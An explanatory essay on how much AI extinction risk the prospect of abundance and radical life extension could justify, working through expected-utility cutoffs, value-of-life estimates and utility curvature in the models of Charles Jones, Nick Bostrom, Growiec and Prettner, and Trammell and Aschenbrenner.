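# Expected abundance, longer lives and the tolerance of catastrophic AI risk

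## What is being traded, and the terms needed to discuss it

Many researchers and company leaders expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make people much richer and lengthen their lives. Some of them also think it could cause human extinction. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how large a chance of extinction such benefits could justify. Pollsters and psychologists study how much risk people actually tolerate and whether the promised benefits make them tolerate more.

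The benefits and dangers of AI probably come together. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that AI seems most likely to threaten everyone in the same scenarios where it raises living standards most.

### Abundance, long life and extinction

Post-scarcity, or abundance, is a state in which goods and services are so plentiful that nobody needs to work to live well. Some things would still be scarce, such as houses on a particular beach. Economists usually model abundance as the result of very fast growth. Jones supposes that AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Forty years at 10% would multiply consumption by about 55. The average American now consumes about $40,000 a year, so a 55-fold rise would give each person about $2.2 million a year if it were shared equally.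 By comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and living standards in the United States are now around 50 times those of the least developed countries.

Radical life extension is medicine that slows or reverses ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), starts from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, roughly 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at about 0.07% permanently, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007), compared with about 40 for the average person alive today. Half would die within about 970 years, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Jones assumes a much smaller gain, in which the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and life expectancy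 doubles from 100 years to 200. Both count as radical life extension, but the sevenfold difference between them can greatly change how much AI risk seems worth accepting.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes four classes: humanity dies out early, stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level with no recovery, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, and analysts worry about these outcomes at least as much as about extinction.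 She also notes that humanity must die out eventually, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature.

The decision models mostly take the simplest case, in which AI either succeeds or promptly kills everyone.

### What people should accept and what they do accept

The normative question is how much risk people ought to accept in return for the benefits. The descriptive question is whether expecting the benefits leads people to tolerate more risk. An answer to one does not settle the other. If a survey found that most people would accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for a cure for ageing, that would not show the bargain was a good one, because they might have misjudged their own interests or not really believed the 5%. And most people might turn the bargain down even if a philosopher proved it was a good one.

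Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences can differ from their interests. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care more about a grandchild than about themselves, or adjust their answers to sound more respectable.

The same gap exists in expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory predicts many real decisions badly, which leaves open whether people should decide by it. The French economist Maurice Allais described one such failure in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. When the choice is instead between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the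 same people choose the chance of $5 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Anyone who maximises expected utility must ignore this shared part and choose the same way both times. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of 29 people showed the pattern Allais described.

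### Expected utility and the risk cutoff

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would give 4.4 and taking it would give 4, so the walker should leave it.

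So people who agree that a successful AI transition is better than the status quo, and that the status quo is better than extinction, can't tell from that ranking alone how much risk to take. They also need to know how much better success would be.

Write U0 for the value of going without AI, U1 for the value of success, and p for the probability of extinction, and set the value of extinction at zero. Deploying AI is then worth (1 − p) × U1 + p × 0. It beats going without when

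(1 − p) × U1 > U0, which is the same as p < 1 − U0/U1.

The risk cutoff, 1 − U0/U1, is the probability of extinction below which deploying AI has a higher expected value than not deploying it. The cutoff is just under 5% if success is only 5% better than the status quo, 50% if it is twice as good, and 80% if it is five times as good. Jones and Bostrom both use this formula but measure value differently. Jones uses the discounted well-being of the whole population over time, while Bostrom, in his simplest model, uses the remaining life expectancy of people now alive.

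A cutoff marks the break-even point and is not a reason to run a risk that high. If success is worth 2 and the status quo is worth 1, deploying at a 49% risk has an expected value of 1.02, which is barely better than doing nothing and could be much worse than deploying something safer later.

Setting extinction at zero is mostly a convention, because adding the same amount to every value never changes which option comes out ahead. U0 and U1 must then measure how much better each outcome is than extinction. The substantive assumption is that the bad outcome is no worse than extinction. A permanent tyranny so miserable that death would be preferable has a value below zero. If that value is −1 and the other values stay at 1 and 2, the cutoff drops from 50% to 33%.

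### What moves the cutoff

Four inputs decide the result: how one values the benefit, who counts, what happens if nobody deploys AI, and how one treats risk itself.

Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. By the formula, anyone who refuses must value the doubled life at less than twice the life they have. Economists use the curvature of utility, written γ, to measure how fast extra consumption or extra years of life lose value as a person has more of them. At γ = 0, every additional dollar counts the same. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. Above 1, utility has an upper limit, no matter how much consumption grows. In one of Jones's examples, moving from roughly γ = 1 to γ = 2 lowers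 the cutoff for acceptable risk from 35% to about 5%.

Ethical views differ on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist matter too, and extinction would prevent all of them. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that at least ten million billion lives are still to come if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. On the impersonal view, those lives belong in both U0 and U1, which pushes the ratio of the two towards 1 and the cutoff towards zero, unless success would also make that long future much better. Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately considers only existing people. Greaves points out that philosophers still dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that the answer depends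 partly on the choice between these views.

The value of going without advanced AI is easy to misjudge because conditions would keep changing. Economies would keep growing, and about 170,000 people die every day. Background mortality is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than AI. Unless medicine changes, those causes will eventually kill everyone now alive. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, which anyone can safely decline to play, and prefers to compare it with a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The surgery comparison accounts better for mortality but worse for consent, since the patient risks only her own life while whoever deploys AI risks everyone's. It also allows for waiting for a better surgeon, an option that the simple cutoff formula does not include.

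Expected utility allows for caution only in the values given to outcomes. Once those are fixed, a 10% chance of losing everything counts for exactly one tenth of the loss. Some philosophers think a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than that. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, sets out four challenges to expected utility, including risk aversion and the possibility that probabilities are imprecise. Imprecision is a problem here because nobody has a record of past AI transitions from which to estimate p.

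### Pricing a year of life

Anyone weighing income against survival needs an exchange rate between them. Economists start from the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. They estimate it from revealed preference (what people accept in practice, such as the extra pay for a dangerous job) or stated preference (what people say they would accept). Jones explained the arithmetic to Dave Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school. At $10 million per life, society would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to spare one person a 1% chance of death. That is more than American GDP per head, about $86,000. This doesn't mean that a person would accept certain death for $10 million, because the figure comes from small risks, and extending it to large ones requires a theory of the curvature of utility.

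To get from a life to a year of life, Jones takes a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Dividing $10 million by 40 gives about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In symbols the ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns the worth of the year into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption. If every dollar mattered equally and a year with no consumption were worth nothing, the ratio would be 1. It is higher because the last dollars a person spends matter much less than the first.

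A ratio of six means that, for small changes, a lasting 1% rise in consumption is worth at most about a one-sixth of 1% chance of death. The ratio is fairly uncertain, though. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million for 2023, the year of Jones's paper, and at $14.2 million for 2025. The same division using $13.2 million gives $330,000 a year and a ratio a little over eight. A higher ratio lowers the risk worth taking for material gains.

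### Yearly risk, one-time risk and dying together

A "1% risk" of extinction can mean a 1% chance each year or a 1% chance in total. In one of Jones's models, the risk recurs for as long as the AI runs, so a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 10% after ten years and 33% after forty. In his other model, the risk occurs only once, when the AI is adopted. The general cutoff formula applies to this one-time risk, so a yearly figure has to be converted before it can be compared with a cutoff.

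Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) combines two kinds of risk in one calculation. Humanity faces a "state risk" for as long as it remains in its present condition, and a one-off "transition risk" when it deploys advanced AI. Waiting adds to the state risk but may reduce the transition risk.

One person's chance of dying also differs from the chance that everyone dies together. Suppose one disaster is certain to kill 10% of the world's eight billion people, chosen at random, and another has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both give each person a 10% chance of death, and both have an expected toll of 800 million. Jones's models treat the two as equal. He acknowledges that many people feel that they are not equal, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

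The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gave the classic argument for treating extinction differently from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the survivors could have a billion years ahead of them. Someone who counts only the people alive today has no such reason to single out the last 1%, and would count it as 80 million more deaths on top of nearly eight billion.

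## How much extinction risk material abundance could justify

Jones's simplest model includes only consumption, not longer lives. A society must decide when to switch off an AI that makes everyone richer while it runs but could also kill everyone.

### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and extinction arrives at a yearly rate δ. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T and takes the whole gamble immediately, and if it survives, everyone consumes the new amount forever. Expected utility is then proportional to

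e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate scale every option equally, so they drop out of the decision. The best T is the one at which another year of AI costs as much as it gains:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

The left side is the expected loss from another year, a chance δ of losing a life worth u(c). The right side is the utility of having g more consumption. Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives the rule

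v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, about six for the average American today. It rises as people get richer, because extra dollars matter less to them and they have a better life to lose. With 10% growth (g) and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ), g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long v(c) takes to rise from six to ten depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1 (log utility), v(c) goes up by one every time consumption multiplies by about 2.7. A rise from six to ten therefore requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's American average, so v(c) reaches ten after consumption has risen by only 57%.

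| Curvature (γ) | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at six, so society should switch the AI off at once, whatever the value of γ. The same holds for any yearly risk above 1.67% (10% divided by six). Under log utility, a society that estimates the risk at 1% a year runs the AI for 40 years, but it never starts if its estimate is 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff and chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

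The one-in-three gamble also offers only a modest gain. Under log utility, the average American's year is worth 6 units now and would be worth 10 after the 55-fold rise. A 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7, which is 12% better than leaving the AI off. With γ = 2, the best available gamble is only 1.4% better.

The log result is also sensitive to the starting ratio. The US Department of Transportation's value of life for 2023 implies a ratio of a little over eight, which shortens the best run from 40 years to about 17 and lowers the total risk from 33% to 16%. However, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts American consumption at $56,000 per person instead of $40,000, and using that figure as well brings the ratio back to about six.

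### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and a starting ratio of six, the utility of a year is

u = 7 − 1/c.

The average American today has consumption c = 1 and a utility of 6. Someone who consumes ten times as much has a utility of 6.9, and someone who consumes a thousand times as much has 6.999. Utility never reaches 7, so no amount of consumption can make life more than one-sixth better than the average American's today.

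Jones's second model applies this to a more realistic choice. Growth now takes time, the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, and the extinction risk comes once, when society adopts the AI. The future counts for less at an effective rate of 2% a year, half of it from mortality. Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% and also a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. For the singularity, the risk cutoff is

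1/(1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × g0/r),

where v is the starting ratio of six, g0 is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate.

The first fraction is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The second is the share of that gap that would remain, averaged over the discounted future, if the economy kept growing at 2%. The cutoff is the product of the two. For γ = 2, the fractions are 1/7 and 1/2, so the cutoff is 7.1%. For γ = 3, they are 1/13 and 1/3, so the cutoff is 2.6%.

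Growth of 10% provides most of the benefit of infinite consumption. With γ = 2, average utility over the discounted future is 6.5 under ordinary growth, 6.83 under 10% growth and 7 under infinite consumption. The increase from 6.5 to 6.83 justifies an extinction risk of 4.9%, and an increase to 7 would justify only about two percentage points more.

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
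|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones gives no figures for γ = 1.5, so that row comes from putting 1.5 into his formulas. The row matters because several economists regard 1.5 as the most realistic value.

At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. This is a good reason to distrust log utility (γ = 1) when the possible gain in consumption is enormous. It doesn't show that γ is 2 rather than, say, 1.2, and the risk cutoffs differ a lot between those values.

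### The evidence on curvature

Two theoretical papers on growth and survival use similar values for the curvature of utility. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also prefer 1.5, and they consider values from 0.7 to 2 to cover the reasonable estimates comfortably. That range includes 1 (log utility) and lower values, at which utility has no ceiling, so a ceiling is likely but not guaranteed.

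The estimates come from everyday choices about work and saving. In a 2006 study that both papers cite, the economist Raj Chetty inferred curvature from how people's working hours respond to their wages. In 1988, Robert Hall studied how consumers shift spending between years when interest rates change. The people in these studies were not considering a 55-fold rise in income or human extinction.

Applying the estimates to AI therefore means extrapolating in two ways. It assumes that curvature stays the same at levels of consumption far above those in the data, and that the number that describes saving and working also describes how much extinction risk humanity should bear. Growiec and Prettner warn about the second assumption. They use the same kind of utility function as Jones, which ties a person's attitude to risk to their willingness to move consumption between years. They call its use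 for existential risk "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

The first leap seems at least as doubtful. A household that spends $2.2 million a year today can buy a bigger house and more help than its neighbours, but it can't buy things that haven't been invented, just as nobody in 1870 could buy a flight across the Atlantic. If AI brought new kinds of goods and experiences, a year of life could become much more than one-sixth better, and the ceiling at γ = 2 would be too low. But growth can't give everyone more of what is inherently scarce, such as status. We can't tell from data on wages and interest rates which effect is bigger, so a cutoff of 5% or 7% depends on a guess about how good life could get.

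### Expecting riches and having them

The prospect of greater wealth can justify a higher extinction risk, but the acceptable risk falls as a society becomes richer. Under the formula u = 7 − 1/c, with no other growth, a society at today's American average (c = 1) could accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%, for unlimited consumption. A society ten times richer with the same preferences could accept only 1 − 6.9/7, or 1.4%, because it already has nearly everything that money can add to life and would lose slightly more if it died out.

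So if AI delivers abundance in stages, each stage should make people less willing to risk extinction for the next. A risk that looks acceptable before the first tenfold rise in income would be too high after it.

Expecting to become rich can be a reason to accept less risk, because people who will become rich without the dangerous AI have less to gain from it. In Jones's singularity formula with γ = 2, doubling ordinary growth from 2% to 4% a year lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 4.8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a related effect. In their model, news of faster future growth justifies stricter safety policy even before anyone is richer, because there is a better future to protect. Abundance can justify extra risk only to the extent that getting it depends on taking that risk. Someone who thinks that today's AI systems, or safer successors, will make the world rich anyway should accept less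 danger from the next one.

Economists studied the link between wealth and safety well before they applied it to AI. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones argued that it is rational for Americans to spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer, because another year of a good life is much more valuable to them than a third car. They projected that optimal health spending would probably exceed 30% of the economy by the middle of the century. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) extended the idea to dangerous technologies and found that a rich enough society may do best to slow its growth or move its researchers towards technologies that save lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth in that model is not harmful in itself, but competes for inventors who would eventually be more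 useful working on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the argument to extinction. In their model, better technology raises both what people could consume and the yearly chance of catastrophe. A planner can lower the danger by giving up some consumption, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society gives up nothing, because it values extra consumption highly and the future isn't yet worth much, so risk rises as technology improves. Once people are rich enough to make large sacrifices, risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves economists have drawn for pollution.

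Under the best policy in this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The planner weighs the benefit of slightly higher consumption against the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the whole future. When γ is above 1, the benefit of another 1% of consumption shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while the value of the future levels off. The yearly risk that the planner tolerates therefore also shrinks towards zero, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. When γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner keeps taking risks, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

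In an illustration with γ = 1.5, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. These numbers aren't a forecast, because some inputs were chosen to make the graph clear. The model also assumes a planner who can impose the sacrifices on everyone. Competing companies and countries may not make them, even when it would be in their common interest.

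Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models in which standing still is safe. This objection applies to Jones's models, where a society that declines AI faces no risk of extinction. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, further progress may lower total risk by producing technical solutions or making people rich enough to pay for safety. That would raise the acceptable risk from an AI that helped with these other dangers. The argument is strongest for dangers that come from living with a technology. For dangers that come from developing a new one, which is how Jones treats AI in his second model, the 2024 paper found that faster progress could raise or lower total risk.

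### Why poorer people may accept more risk

The same reasoning applies to rich and poor people living at the same time. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1 years of consumption. For someone on half the American average (c = 0.5), that is 2.5, so an AI that brought 10% growth would be worth running for them at a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%. For the average American the limit is 1.7%, and for someone on twice the average it is 0.8%. The limit is higher for poorer people because they gain more from each extra dollar, even if they understand the danger and care about living as much as anyone else. Jones draws this conclusion both for the poorest countries and for people on low incomes in the United States.

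The case for poorer people accepting more risk holds only if they actually get the money. In Jones's models, everyone gets the same growth. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies and data centres, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction for a much smaller benefit. The decision also has to be made for everyone together, because an AI that could cause extinction endangers even people who would never have accepted the risk.

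Redistribution could achieve much of the same good without the danger. By the formula u = 7 − 1/c, raising one person from half the American average to the average adds one unit of utility, as much as giving an average American infinite wealth. The strong curvature of this formula makes abundance valuable to poor people, but it also means that most of that value could be provided cheaply in other ways, at least where governments are willing.

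The formula breaks down for the very poor. At one-seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, u is zero, and below that it is negative. Taken literally, this means anyone living on less would be better off dead. Average living standards in the poorest countries are well below that line, and people there plainly value their lives. Poorer people probably do have reason to accept more risk for growth, as the model implies, but we can't use it to work out how much more the world's poorest should accept.

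### Why another model allows far less risk

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones but reach a much stricter answer. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% under an AI that has taken over the main economic and political decisions. They think growth that fast would require such a takeover because human decision-makers would be too slow. With a discount rate of 3%, they find that society could accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if γ = 1, 0.28% if γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ = 2.

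Jones's formulas give 10% or more at γ = 1.5, so the two models must differ in something besides curvature, mainly in how they value life. Jones uses the compensation people demand for taking small risks of death, and values a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and derive the value of life from their utility formula. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is roughly the figure one gets by measuring a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars and setting subsistence at $1 a year.

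On that scale, with γ = 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is $17 million per year of life, more than American regulators use for a whole life. If a year of life is instead valued at six years of consumption, with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates unchanged, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The strict result therefore comes mostly from an implausibly high value of life, although Growiec and Prettner attribute it to a realistic degree of risk aversion.

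At γ = 1 the problem is much smaller, because a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption in their model. Their log-utility results, including those on timing, are therefore more useful. In Jones's second model, extinction happens either immediately or never. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that serves people well at first and turns harmful later, when nobody can correct it. Under log utility, society would accept 30% growth even if extinction were certain, as long as it came at least 42 years later. This strange result arises because the model discounts the distant future and places no special value on humanity's survival.

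In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner question whether extinction can be valued like individual death. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but nothing makes up for the death of everyone. Estimates based on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs miss this difference, so they may set the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk too high.

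Others have modified Jones's model, raising or lowering the cutoff. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* begins with a version in which AI brings infinite consumption and doubles lifespans, which gives a cutoff of about 30%. If AI also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff depends on the ethical weight given to additional people. It is 52% if they all count equally, 36% if they count for less as the population grows, and 8% if their value diminishes more sharply.

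Another change to Jones's models is to let people make the AI safer. Jones takes the extinction risk as given, though he acknowledges that safety research might lower it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and safety research. In one scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing the safety research first cuts this to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgments, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But when a modest delay lowers the risk that much, a gamble that passes Jones's test can still be a bad choice, because doing the safety research first is much better.

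### Paying to lower the risk

The same models can be used to estimate how much people should pay to avoid extinction. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption a society would give up, every year forever, to have AI's abundance without its dangers. With log utility, it would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of later extinction, it would give up about 25%, and at least 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates they try.

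The 87.5% figure is so high because growth is so fast. At 30% a year, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it forever means reaching every level of wealth seven years late. That delay is fairly small compared with a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. The loss would still be severe at first, when people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume today. The figure also depends on the abundance arriving, so it is a poor guide to what a government should spend now.

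In a 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and considers how much the United States should spend to make it safer, counting only people who are alive today. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending up to 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the risk completely. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones uses the pandemic only as a rough benchmark and doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

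Money probably can't remove all of the risk, so Jones also builds a model in which spending has limited and diminishing effects. In the main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

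These results are too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of an average person's life, as of ten years from now, at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The model seems to count the cost of only one year of spending, though the spending lasts for ten. If the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is nothing. The simulations use the same formula, so they also overstate the best amount.

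Large spending still makes sense if the risk is higher. Counting the spending in all ten years, the same formula justifies 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His headline numbers are therefore about right for someone who accepts those estimates, but not for the 1% risk he assumed.

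The answer also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. The assumption that a year of GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk could be far too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which would pay for the most promising research. A simpler test, which avoids that assumption, is to compare a programme's cost with the value of the risk reduction it achieves. At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one-hundredth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. Any programme that achieves this for less is worth its cost, even ignoring the benefits to foreigners and future generations. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly grown since then, but $340 billion is several thousand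 times the 2020 figure.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make the same case for catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on prevention. They also argue that democratic governments shouldn't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

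## How much extinction risk longer lives could justify

Once people are comfortable, more money makes each year of their lives only slightly better. Medicine could give them many more years, and in most models those added years justify a much higher extinction risk than more wealth does.

### Why extra years count for more than extra money

Jones explains the difference by noting that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Suppose a person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and AI adds a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Her chance of still being alive after T years is

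e^(−(δ + m)T).

A person's chance of survival depends only on the sum of her ordinary mortality rate and the extinction rate. If AI cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year and adds a 0.4% yearly risk of extinction, her total risk of death falls from 1% to 0.9% a year, so she is safer even if AI never makes her richer.

Extra consumption improves a life much less than extra years do. With γ = 2, doubling the average American's consumption makes a year of life about 8% better, while doubling the number of equally good years makes the whole life twice as good, unless later years count for less.

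Jones adds longer lives to his second model, the one with a one-time extinction risk. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and raises growth to 10%, the risk cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3. He doesn't report the cutoffs for longer lives without the extra growth, but his formula gives the figures in the third column.

| Curvature (γ) | Cutoff for 10% growth only | Cutoff for halved mortality only | Cutoff for both |
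|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify an extinction risk of up to about 25% at every value of γ. Halving mortality lowers the model's effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5% a year. A constant stream of well-being is worth 50 times its yearly value at 2% (1 divided by 0.02) and 67 times at 1.5%. The future is therefore a third more valuable, which gives the 25% limit. If later years counted as much as earlier ones, doubling everyone's lifespan would double the value of the future and justify a risk of 50%.

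The result depends heavily on how much the model discounts the future. In a version with infinite consumption and γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, which raises the highest extinction risk worth accepting for halved mortality from 30% to 91%. At the new rate, the future loses value at 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 11 times as much with AI. A slightly different discount rate would give a very different result, so the 91% is better read as a warning about the model's sensitivity than as an estimate.

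Ordinary death and extinction are equally bad only to someone who cares about nothing but her own survival. A parent who wants her children to outlive her would consider extinction worse.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model leaves out wealth and counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. He puts the average at 40, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. The choice is between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

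(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any extinction risk p below 97%.

Bostrom also lets AI improve the quality of each year. If L0 and L1 are the years left without AI and after success, and q0 and q1 are the quality of those years, the cutoff is

1 − (q0 × L0)/(q1 × L1).

Bostrom calculates how much extinction risk longer lives could justify in the 1,400-year case and in a case where people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains unsolved.

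| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life barely affects the cutoff when the gain in years is enormous, but it matters a lot when the gain is 20 years. If γ is 2, higher consumption can make the average American's life at most one-sixth better in Jones's model, so a tenfold improvement would have to come from something else. With a one-sixth improvement, the cutoff for the 60-year case would be 43%.

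Bostrom has clarified that the 97% figure is the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that he isn't calling a 97% risk acceptable. The figure also refers to the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that AI escapes human control. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a failed launch, so the tolerable chance of failure could be even higher, but only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

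In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months without a bypass, while her daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rises. The operation might kill her, but if it works, she gains many healthier years. Writers such as Hunt and Yampolskiy make the rival comparison with Russian roulette.

Playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17% risk of death and offers no gain. If survivors gained 1,400 years of life, the go/no-go formula would favour playing even with five bullets. The two analogies therefore differ mostly in how much survivors gain and what happens to people who decline.

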